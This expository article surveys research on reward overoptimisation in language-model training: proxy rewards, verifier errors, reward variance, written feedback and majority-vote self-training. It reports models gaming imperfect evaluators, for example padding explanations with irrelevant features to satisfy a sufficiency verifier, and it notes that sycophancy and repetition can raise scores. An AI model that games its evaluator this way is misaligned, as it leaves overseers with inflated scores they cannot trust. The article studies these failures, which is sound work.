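Sycophancy is one way in which a rising score can accompany worse replies. Shapira and colleagues' proof contains a general rule for when this happens. Let T be the true reward and r the proxy. As the KL penalty weakens and 1/β grows, the average true reward of the best policy π changes at the rate

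$$\frac{d\,E_\pi[T]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}_\pi(T,\,r).$$

Quality therefore falls when the current policy's higher-scoring replies tend to be worse. The covariance between score and quality can be positive at the start and negative later, because the policy's replies change. A reward model that distinguishes good replies from terrible ones may be useless once the policy stops producing terrible ones, and harmful if it also gives higher scores to padded replies than to concise ones.

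Some errors in a proxy never cause the true reward to decline. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, so it picks the same reply with the proxy as with the true reward. The same is true of any distortion that preserves the order. If three replies deserve 1, 2 and 3 points and the reward model gives them 10, 20 and 1,000, best-of-n still picks the third. In reinforcement learning, the exaggerated scores make the policy move further for a given β, but better replies still get higher scores, so the true reward doesn't fall.

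Errors in the proxy's ranking can do harm even if they affect very few replies. Suppose a reply's quality equals its percentile in that ranking, from 0 to 1, except that the top 1% exploit a flaw in the proxy and have a quality of 0. The average quality is then 0.49. Choosing the top-ranked reply out of 10 raises the average to 0.81, but choosing the top-ranked out of 100 lowers it to 0.36, because the 100 replies usually include an exploit.

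Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four ways true quality can change as selection becomes stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state a theorem that, for best-of-n and similar methods, quality changes direction at most once, whatever the true reward.

In best-of-n sampling, quality can change direction more than once as the number of samples grows. Suppose replies are good only if their proxy scores fall between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%. The chance that the highest-scoring reply is good rises from 40% with one sample to 61% with three, falls to 5% with 50 and rises again to 63% with 1,000. There is at most one turning point if average quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. An engineer who finds a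 peak can't assume it is the only one without knowing something about the proxy's errors.

Quality may also stay the same while the score rises. Wahi reports a case in which revising a language model's instructions raised a judge's pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new instructions used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

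### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of quality rising and then falling. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. In each of 100,000 pairs of replies, this model labelled the reply it scored higher as the better one. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels and optimised a language model against each proxy. They used the 6-billion-parameter model's scores as the true reward.

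They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. The true reward, counted from its starting value, closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d),$$

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. The terms with a describe the initial gain, and those with b describe how the gain is lost. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

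Best-of-n covers this distance slowly because its KL divergence, by the standard formula, is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 samples and only 10 for 60,000. If the gain peaked at 100 samples, it would take about 5 million to lose all of it. Gao and colleagues chose their formula for the gain using up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed its predictions with up to 60,000.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so the true reward declined later. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at nearly the same distance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier on the same curve, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

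They attribute the decline mainly to replies unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. As described earlier, independent and normally distributed errors alone would not have caused a decline.

The main caveat is that the "true" reward was also a model's score. The curves show how a small model's scores diverge from a larger model's, but they don't show how far either diverges from what people want. If the larger model had favoured answers that agreed with the user, a more sycophantic policy would have counted as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and human intent, which includes rater bias.

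The same limit applies to a check that Lambert describes. Researchers split a set of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised a policy against one of the models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that model no longer carried over to the other. The comparison reveals quirks of a single reward model, but it would miss a bias that runs through all the ratings, because that bias would raise both scores.

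### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to a better true reward, but they couldn't find a clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true rewards of possible replies are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the limit on KL divergence, and p the share of replies that are relevant to a given prompt, they prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

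$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The formula combines two limits. The first is that a policy that stays within a KL divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K), however good the information from the comparisons. The second comes from the number of comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and only about 2pM of those are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other replies, so the policy can't do better than the best of the relevant ones, which is about σ√(2 ln(2pM)) above average.

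The KL limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. A tighter limit wastes information, while a looser one risks letting the model exploit the proxy's mistakes. More data helps, but with sharply diminishing returns. If the peak gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise the gain by only 40%, and doubling the gain would take about 130 billion comparisons.

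To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, so the data support slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. They also increased M by adding new prompts, so some of the gain may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons.

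Their theory also changes how to interpret the decline in the 2022 curves. In the proof, the proxy gives each reply its expected true reward given the comparisons, much like the shrunken estimates that correct the optimizer's curse. With this proxy, loosening the KL limit can't lower the expected true reward. A shortage of data therefore limits the possible gain but doesn't by itself make quality fall. Quality falls only if the reward model's scores are too high for the replies that optimisation favours.

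The experiments still had no human raters, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing replies instead of training a policy. When they added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, the slow growth persisted with a slightly looser fit. The noise followed the Bradley-Terry model, so it reversed close comparisons most often, but the better reply was still more likely to win each comparison. A bias towards agreement, however, can make the worse reply more likely to win, and the reward model then learns the wrong order more reliably as M grows.

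## How finely must an evaluator discriminate for the right thing to be learned?

An evaluator needs discrimination, which means separating the outputs that the current policy produces. A policy may learn almost nothing from an evaluator that lacks it, even if the evaluator ranks every reply correctly. Rater bias is a different problem, which does harm by putting replies in the wrong order.

### Groups without a contrast

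Suppose a verifier that never makes mistakes judges eight outputs for each prompt. If each output passes with probability p, the chance that a group contains both a pass and a failure is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8.$$

The chance that a group contains both passes and failures is 99% at a pass rate of 50%, 57% at 90% and about 8% at 99%. In all the other groups, every advantage is zero. A policy that improves from 50% to 99% therefore gets a usable comparison from about one thirteenth as many groups, even though the verifier is just as accurate. The formula is symmetric, so a prompt that the policy solves 1% of the time also gives a usable comparison in about 8% of groups.

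An average pass rate can hide how many groups lack a contrast between right and wrong replies. If a policy always solves half of the prompts and never solves the rest, its pass rate is 50%, but no group has a contrast. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that variation in pass rate between prompts can only raise the share of groups without a contrast. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K with four replies per prompt. If the model had solved every problem 25% of the time, about 32% of groups would have had no contrast. In their logged run, 69% had none, mostly because all four replies were wrong.

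Accuracy rose from 25.5% to 28.4% with groups of four, and to 81.7% with groups of eight. Nie and colleagues attribute the difference to the missing contrasts, but these can't directly explain all of it. At the same pass rates, doubling the group size at most doubles the share of groups with a contrast, while the improvement was about nineteen times as large. Compounding may explain some of the rest, because a model that starts to solve harder problems also gets more contrasts from them.

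A pass-or-fail verifier can't distinguish between two failures, however different they are. A reward model gives nearly every reply a different score, but the differences may still be too small to learn much from.

### Accuracy and reward variance

Benchmarks usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of reply pairs that it ranks in the same order as the true reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that the speed of training also depends on reward variance:

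$$\mathrm{Var}_\pi(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,E\left[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\right],$$

where y and y′ are two independent replies from the current policy to the same prompt. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Variance depends on the size of the gaps, and on how often the policy produces the replies on either side of them.

The simplest case shows why variance limits speed. Suppose each reply has its own parameter, training follows the plain policy gradient, and there is no KL penalty. If reply i has probability π_i and advantage A_i, its parameter changes at the rate π_iA_i, and the average score rises at the rate

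$$\sum_i \pi_i^2 A_i^2 \;\le\; \sum_i \pi_i A_i^2 = \mathrm{Var}_\pi(r).$$

The average score therefore can't rise faster than the reward variance.

Razin and colleagues prove a more general limit that covers language models and allows for a KL penalty. The time needed to raise the average of any reward, including the true one, by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start of training. Low variance makes the gradient small, and the proof shows that it can't grow quickly. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower bound tenfold.

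The actual delay can be longer than this minimum. Shrinking every score gap to a tenth of its size cuts the variance by a factor of 100. Without a KL penalty, training then takes ten times as long, while the theorem's minimum rises only 4.6-fold.

A policy can learn faster from a less accurate reward model. Suppose a policy gives three replies to a prompt, and two reward models score them as follows.

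| Reply | Probability | True reward | Accurate model's score | Less accurate model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Good | 40% | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Excellent | 10% | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |

The second model ranks the mediocre reply above the good one, but its reward variance is almost 2,000 times as large. Under the plain policy gradient, the true reward at first rises about seven times as fast with the second model as with the first.

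The paper proves that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow because it gives nearly equal scores to all the replies the policy is likely to write. Another reward model ranks almost every pair of replies in the wrong order, yet training with it is fast because it scores one excellent reply far above the rest. How fast depends on how often the policy already writes that reply.

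The result also depends on the training method. If GRPO divides the advantages in the example by their standard deviation, learning is about six times as fast with the accurate model as with the other one. Dividing restores the size of small gaps, but it magnifies the errors in them by the same factor.

To keep the same reliability, an evaluator's errors have to shrink in proportion to the differences in quality between the policy's replies. Suppose the quality of the replies has a standard deviation of 1 and a rater's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives a reliability of 0.8. If the policy improves until the standard deviation in quality is only 0.1, the same rater's reliability falls to about 0.04, and GRPO acts almost entirely on noise. Restoring a reliability of 0.8 would require averaging 100 independent ratings per reply.

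### Accurate rewards that taught slowly

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. They trained it with RLOO, which compares each reply's reward with the average reward of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The reward model ArmoRM supplied the true reward. They trained five proxies on pairs of replies that ArmoRM had labelled, varying how many pairs came from the policy. They also made a compressed version of ArmoRM's scores, which kept the order of the replies but narrowed the gaps between scores. The table shows three of the proxies and the two perfectly accurate rewards, ArmoRM's original and compressed scores, all adjusted to a common scale.

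| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on replies in a public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

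The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one proxy worked better than the true reward itself. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's replies. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

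These correlations cover only a handful of rewards. Among the five trained proxies, variance and accuracy on the policy's replies rose together, so those five can't show which of the two mattered. The evidence that variance matters separately comes from the two perfectly accurate rewards, one of which the researchers flattened. The last column of the table also shows that results on a public dataset can mislead, since the proxy that did best on that dataset was the worst of the five at ranking the replies it would have to judge in training.

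Variance also speeds up movement in a wrong direction. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models. The reward model with the lowest score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, had the highest variance for every starting model. Models trained with it gained the most on its own scores, but their true reward did not rise to match. Which reward model raised the true reward most depended on the starting model, so no single ranking of reward models could have been right for all of them. Even in the first experiment, the high-variance proxies had an advantage only in short runs. With longer training, the true reward levels off sooner under a proxy and may fall.

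### Explanations with an exact score

ArmoRM is itself a model, so its "true" reward may be wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task whose true reward a program can compute exactly. A list of rules determines whether an AI agent may use a tool, based on ten features such as the user's role, the destination of the data and any past violations. A language model sees a case, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences. A program then identifies the features cited in the explanation.

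The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough to check them all. The program can therefore find every minimal sufficient reason: a set of features that settles the decision whatever the others are, and that contains nothing superfluous. Apart from penalties for excess length or a wrong decision, an explanation scores

$$\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

P is the share of the cited features that belong to at least one minimal reason. R is the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation covers. If an explanation cites the three relevant features and five irrelevant ones, P is 3/8, R is 1 and the score is 0.55.

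The researchers degraded this scorer in seven ways. Before training, they tested each version on prepared explanations, some faithful, some padded with irrelevant features and some wrong. They measured its selection error over pairs with different true rewards:

$$s = P(\text{verifier prefers the worse one}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{tie}).$$

A verifier that ranks every pair correctly has a selection error, s, of 0, and a coin toss has 0.5. When a pass-or-fail verifier with independent errors compares a good output with a bad one, s equals (1 − J)/2, where J is Youden's J.

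They then trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps against each version, with eight explanations per step, while the exact scorer recorded the true reward of every output. Before training, the model scored 0.731 on 96 new cases. Where the table gives two results, they come from two random seeds.

| Verifier | What it checks | Selection error | Steps with no signal | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
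| Exact | Everything | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.209 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | R, but not P | 0.193 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | The stated decision | 0.453 | 137 | 0.714 |
| 5% noise | Everything, with 5% of features flipped | 0.080 | 0 | 0.821 |
| 15% noise | Everything, with 15% flipped | 0.192 | 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
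| 30% noise | Everything, with 30% flipped | 0.351 | 0 | 0.641 |
| Outdated rules | Everything, with one rule missing | 0.066 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse categories | Everything, but confuses similar features | 0.036 | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | Everything, but a model picks out the features | 0.090 | 26 | 0.865 |

### Padding, silence, dilution and no harm

Training with the sufficiency verifier taught the model to cite unnecessary features. If a set of features settles the decision, adding more can't change that, so citing everything is always safe. In the first run, this verifier scored the finished model at 0.940 on the new cases, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The average number of cited features rose during training from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. The explanations became slightly shorter, so a check on length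 would have missed the extra features. The recall-only verifier had the same weakness and scored its finished model at 0.974, while the true reward was 0.692.

Under the outcome-only verifier, the model mostly stopped learning. Almost every explanation already stated the right decision, so all eight usually got the same score, and 137 of the 150 steps gave no training signal. The final true reward of 0.714 is within the margin of error of the starting value. This verifier had the highest selection error in the table, but the model still ended up better than it did under the sufficiency verifier. Selection error counts a tie as half a mistake, even though a tie only removes training signal and doesn't push the model toward the worse explanation, as a reversed pair does.

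Noise spoiled some of the signal at every step. With ten features, a flip rate of 15% per feature alters about 80% of explanations. Arunkumar and colleagues describe the effect as dilution. That fits the run with 5% noise, which ended close to the exact-score runs. It doesn't fully fit the other three, which ended below the starting 0.731, because slower learning alone can't make a model worse. Scatter from the noisy updates may have caused the decline. Under an earlier recipe with larger steps, smaller groups and no limit on gradient size, 15% noise drove the true reward down to 0.083. One exact-score run under that recipe also fell, to 0.401, so the recipe was part of the problem.

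The last three verifiers in the table gave wrong scores but mostly kept explanations in the right order, and they did little or no harm. The one with outdated rules gave scores of only 0.619 and 0.458 late in training, yet both models trained with it finished within the range of the exact-score runs. The language-model judge initially scored explanations well above their true reward, so the researchers expected hacking. Its selection error of 0.090 predicted the outcome better, although this was a single run.

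The verifiers with a selection error below 0.1 all ended within 0.07 of the exact-score average of 0.871, while those with an error of 0.19 or above all ended at least 0.15 below it. No verifier had an error between 0.1 and 0.19, so the experiment doesn't show where an evaluator becomes too coarse, and that point would probably differ for another task.

The researchers also conclude that verifiers whose scores are too high on average do more damage than those whose scores are too low. They fitted the formula

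$$\text{loss of true reward} \approx \beta\, s\, u,$$

where the loss is relative to the exact-score average and u is the share of steps that gave a signal. The constant β was 1.81 for verifiers that scored too high and 0.77 for those that scored too low. But the sufficiency verifier and the one with 15% noise had similar selection errors, and they cost about the same: 0.204 and 0.232 for the first, 0.193 and 0.223 for the second. Their constants differ because the sufficiency verifier did its damage in roughly half as many useful steps. Over a whole run of this length, its optimism made little difference.

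### What did not replicate

The researchers repeated the experiment in a second software framework, with eight configurations and two language models. Training with the sufficiency verifier again produced a worse model than training with the exact score in all ten comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The four patterns also reappeared in the two configurations that tested every verifier.

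The amount of damage did not replicate. The sufficiency verifier caused an average loss of 0.218 in the original runs, but only 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether the number of trainable parameters, the numerical precision or more optimisation explained the gap, and none did. The formula's constants fell to 0.565 and 0.175, so the formula can't predict losses in a new set-up.

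Two of the new results complicate the original picture. Optimism now made a visible difference over whole runs: 15% noise lowered performance by only about 0.02, while the sufficiency verifier typically lowered it by about 0.08 and the recall-only verifier by 0.122. With one seed, the outcome-only verifier lowered performance by 0.094, about as much as the sufficiency verifier, so a policy that gets almost no signal can still drift.

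The loss also depended on the starting model. Phi-3.5-mini lost only 0.017 under the sufficiency verifier after weak initial training. When better initial training raised the exact-score run from 0.672 to 0.764, the loss grew to 0.087. A weak model may be unable to exploit a flaw that a stronger one can, so a pilot run on a weak model could make a verifier look safer than it is.

Even an exact score can be a poor measure of whether an explanation is concise. The exact score stopped separating good explanations from padded ones on real access rules that the researchers had adapted from public software. The model trained to pad got the highest average score there, 0.779 compared with 0.728 for the untrained model, though the margins of error overlapped. About 70% of the features it cited counted as relevant, so padding did little to lower its score.

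### When better accuracy bought little

The sufficiency verifier shows how much damage a modest selection error can do, but in mathematics a large improvement in accuracy has had surprisingly little effect. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to decide whether an answer matches a reference. These models were right about 97% of the time on a test set covering four kinds of question, compared with 65.9% for Math-Verify, a widely used rule-based checker. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that using xVerify as the reward improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

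Part of the explanation is that the overall comparison exaggerates the difference for mathematics, because it includes multiple-choice and classification questions, which Math-Verify wasn't built for and does badly on. On mathematics alone, Math-Verify was right 86.7% of the time and xVerify about 96%.

The kind of error matters as well. In mathematics, rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong answers, but they reject some right ones because of how the model wrote them. A policy can learn to avoid these rejections, and Gupta and Joshi note that policies learned to put their answers in the box that Math-Verify reads. But the test set contains answers from 15 language models under eight styles of prompt, and its creators added variations in wording and notation. Much of xVerify's advantage may therefore come from handling formats that a trained policy no longer uses.

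An evaluator's accuracy can matter more when it is low. In one study in the survey, judges that were right at most 81% of the time left a policy worse than it started, while those that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. Plesner and colleagues found that a policy's best score was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter model as its verifier, compared with 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. But another judge in the survey, which works through a checklist, trained better policies than specialised reward models did, despite being less accurate on RewardBench.

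### Written feedback instead of a score

Each of these evaluators reduces its judgement to a single score. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. When 99% of outputs pass, it carries only 0.08 bits on average. In *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say*, the Stanford AI Lab compares an evaluator that returns only a score to a judge who tastes a cake, likes the ganache, wants more cherries and writes down only "4/5". The baker may have to bake many more cakes to find out that the cake needs more cherries.

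In *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025), a language model proposes a new version of a text, such as a computer program or the written formula of a molecule. An evaluator compares it with the best version so far, picks the better one and explains why. The language model reads all the evaluator's past comments before it proposes the next version. This process improves the text without changing the language model's parameters.

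They used it to search for molecules that bind to six proteins, scoring each candidate by simulated binding strength and by how closely it resembled a usable drug.

| Feedback to the language model | Average score over six proteins |
|---|---|
| Verdict and comments | 9.91 |
| Verdict only | 8.17 |
| None | 8.13 |
| Comments on the wrong molecules | 7.81 |

The comments made nearly all the difference, and the verdict alone was barely better than no feedback. Learning from a single number can still work, though. REINVENT, a reinforcement-learning method that does change its model, averaged 8.90 from numerical scores. A training algorithm can add up many small differences, while a language model gets little information from reading only "better" or "worse".

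The Stanford AI Lab reports that Feedback Descent needed 3.8 times fewer binding simulations than REINVENT. The comments it received also contained new information, including chemical properties and similar known compounds, and its language model had a description of each protein, so the methods differed in more than whether the feedback came as words or numbers. Feedback Descent also beat GRPO by 3 to 21 points on four tasks that involved improving a model's instructions. The GRPO results came from an earlier paper that used the same limit on attempts.

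Comments can also mislead. Shuffling them between molecules gave a worse average result than giving no feedback. Lee and colleagues tested partial shuffling on three proteins and describe the decline as graceful, but the results show no clear trend. On two of the proteins, shuffling half the comments did less harm than shuffling a quarter. They acknowledge that the method needs a strong evaluator, which some fields lack.

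Written feedback mainly improves the search for better candidates. The evaluator's verdict still determines which candidate is kept, so if the simulation overrates a certain kind of molecule, good feedback will help the language model find that kind sooner.

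## What happens when the learner supplies its own feedback?

The evaluators discussed so far have been separate from the learner, even when they were language models themselves. A learner can also produce its own feedback, using its earlier estimates or the answers it has just given. This feedback is easy to get, but a mistake by the learner can then affect the feedback and help raise the score that the mistake receives.

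### Estimates built on other estimates

Q-learning, an older reinforcement-learning method, estimates how much reward will eventually follow each action in each situation. It doesn't wait to see the eventual outcome. After each action, it moves its estimate for that action towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where r is the reward it just received, s′ is the new situation, and Q(s′, a′) is its own current estimate for action a′ there. The discount γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

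The highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average, which is the optimizer's curse again. Suppose a situation offers ten actions, all worthless and all leading back to the same situation, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 1.54. With a discount of 0.9, one round of updates raises the average estimate from 0 to 1.39. If every update adds fresh error, the next maximum is 1.54 above this new average, so the estimates rise to 2.63 and then to 3.76. An average overestimate of b becomes 0.9(b + 1.54) in the next round, and it settles where the two are equal:

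$$b = \frac{0.9 \times 1.54}{1 - 0.9} \approx 13.9.$$

Feeding the maximum back into the estimates has multiplied the original error of 1.54 by nine. All ten estimates are too high by the same amount on average, so the learner chooses among the actions as well as before, but it chooses less well between situations. After five rounds the estimates average 5.7, so the learner prefers staying with ten worthless actions to taking a certain reward of 5 elsewhere.

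Thrun and Schwartz described this bias in 1993. Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning (2010), keeps two sets of estimates based on different experience. One set picks the best-looking action and the other estimates that action's value. Errors in the second set don't affect the pick, so in this example the overestimate disappears. When the actions differ in value, the estimate can be too low instead, because the first set sometimes picks an inferior action.

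Even ordinary Q-learning receives real rewards from outside. Some methods for training language models use none.

### Rewarding the most common answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (*TTRL*, 2025) trained language models on test problems without the answers, an approach they call test-time reinforcement learning. The model answers each problem 64 times, and its most common answer becomes the label. Training then uses 32 of those answers, each of which earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. On AIME 2024, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9% to 40.2%.

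At the start, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. A correct label makes every reward correct, and even with a wrong label, a wrong reply correctly gets zero unless it matches the label. The untrained model's wrong answers were widely scattered, and its most common answer made up only 16.6% of its replies on average. The 92% figure implies that only about 13% of the replies to the problems with wrong labels were misjudged. *TR-ICRL* (2026) reports a similar gap on the same test, with 16.56% of labels and 71.71% of rewards correct.

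Zuo and colleagues regard the accurate rewards as a reliable basis for learning, but the 92% accuracy is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a verifier can judge most replies correctly and still have a J of zero or less. Suppose that, out of 100 replies to a problem, 15 give the same wrong answer, 5 are right and the other 80 are scattered across other wrong answers. The majority label judges 80% of the replies correctly, but it accepts none of the right ones and 16% of the wrong ones. Its J is therefore −0.16, and training on this problem favours the wrong answer that the 15 replies share.

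The benefit therefore has to begin with the problems where the majority is right. If each problem simply moved to its own majority answer, the model would end up as accurate as its initial votes. In fact it can do better. On AMC, another set of competition problems, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer was right 50.8% of the time with 1,024 votes, while single answers from the trained model were right 68.1% of the time. (The later paper that makes this comparison labels the test AIME 2024, but the trained model's score is the one Zuo and colleagues report for AMC.)

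Some of the extra improvement probably comes from changes that help on every problem, such as giving shorter replies. When Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on the easiest MATH-500 problems, its average reply shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Replies were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the untrained model may often have been cut off before it finished. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on MATH-500 with random rewards, so its gains there are weak evidence for voting. Llama-3.1-8B provides stronger evidence, because random rewards did little for Llama models and voting raised its MATH-500 score from 48.6% to 63.7%.

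### When more votes help

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two reasons for a wrong label. The sample may be too small to identify the model's most common answer, or that answer may be wrong.

Taking more samples per vote helps only if the right answer is already the most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, a particular wrong answer 25% of the time, and scattered answers otherwise. The right answer beats that wrong answer in about 70% of votes with 64 samples and in 98% with 1,024. If the two percentages are reversed, extra samples make the wrong answer win more reliably, and training then makes it more common still. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cycle in which a popular wrong answer gains a larger share of the vote in every round.

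### Sharpening

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a model is rewarded for matching the majority of its own answers, the probability that it gives its initial majority answer approaches 1. The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes some progress. With a KL penalty of weight β, a full round of optimisation would multiply the majority answer's odds by e^(1/β). Real updates move only part of the way, but each round starts from the new policy, so the gains accumulate. He and colleagues call the result sharpening, because training concentrates the model's existing distribution of answers without adding anything to it.

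The KL penalty in the proof is relative to the previous round's policy, so it never stops the process. A penalty relative to the starting model would limit the total increase in the odds to a factor of e^(1/β). The researchers tried a weight of β = 0.005, which makes that factor e²⁰⁰, so it isn't surprising that the penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

In tests on four individual problems, the majority answer stayed the same while its share rose from between 7% and 15% to more than 98% within 50 steps. In another experiment, the researchers trained a separate copy of a model on each of 25 problems, rewarding replies to which the model itself gave a high average log probability per token. Training changed whether the model's most likely answer was right on only three problems. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its original answer, whether right or wrong.

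Confidence rewards like this one need no vote, but they favour short replies if the reward is the probability of the whole reply. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, while a hundred such tokens have a joint probability of less than 0.00003. Models trained this way gave overly brief answers. Averaging confidence over the tokens removes this advantage, but a model can then raise its score by repeating itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting and a measure called self-certainty, which rewards the model for being less undecided about each token, deteriorated more slowly.

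### The longer runs

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority rewards worked at least as well as true labels. Then the model's accuracy fell while its majority reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one run the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps.

Part of this fall is unavoidable. Wrong answers correctly receive zero reward only while they are scattered. Once all the replies to a problem agree, the rewards for that problem are either all correct or all wrong, so the share of correct rewards drops to the share of correct labels. The protection that Zuo and colleagues observed therefore disappears as the method makes the replies agree.

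Changing the settings mostly affected when training collapsed. With 32 replies per problem it collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted one full pass through the data. Even the most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes. He et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable, which goes somewhat beyond their evidence. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model's outputs kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout its run, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would have collapsed later.

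Average scores can also hide damage. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models in which, after majority-vote training, the models could no longer solve 21.6% of problems and newly solved only 0.7%, although first-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose. This can happen when a model becomes more consistent on the problems it can still solve.

### Why small sets are safer

Sharpening alone doesn't explain the collapse. If the model simply settled on its initial majority answer to each problem, accuracy would level off at the accuracy of those initial votes. But Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Self-Belief Misleads* that the labels became less accurate before performance dropped sharply, so something must have turned correct majorities into wrong ones.

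The size of the training set may affect whether training remains stable. He et al. trained on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps. Training remained stable on sets of up to 128 problems, but on sets of 512 or more, rewards rose while accuracy fell. The contrast between 32 and 512 problems held across three random seeds. Training on the 40 problems of one AMC test also worked, and improved the model's score on AIME 2024 as well.

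Small sets can be safe even when their labels are wrong. He and colleagues also chose 32 problems for which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the labels was correct, yet the model still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC. They suggest that the model learns a few isolated answers without changing its general behaviour. Its KL divergence from the starting model was only 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems, and about twice that on 512. GRPO also limits the damage, because the advantages become zero once all the replies to a problem agree. With 32 problems, each one appears in every batch, so its replies soon agree.

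Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the effect of size with a mathematical model. Each of N problems has two possible answers, + and −, and half of the problems initially lean each way. The log odds of + on problem i, written z_i, depend partly on a parameter for that problem and partly on one that all the problems share. The shared parameter could represent a preference for a certain number, for example. When three replies vote on each problem, the log odds change at the rate

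$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\overline{F}, \qquad F = p(1-p)(2p-1),$$

where p is the probability of +, η is the step size, λ is the strength of the shared parameter's effect, and F̄ is the average of F over all problems.

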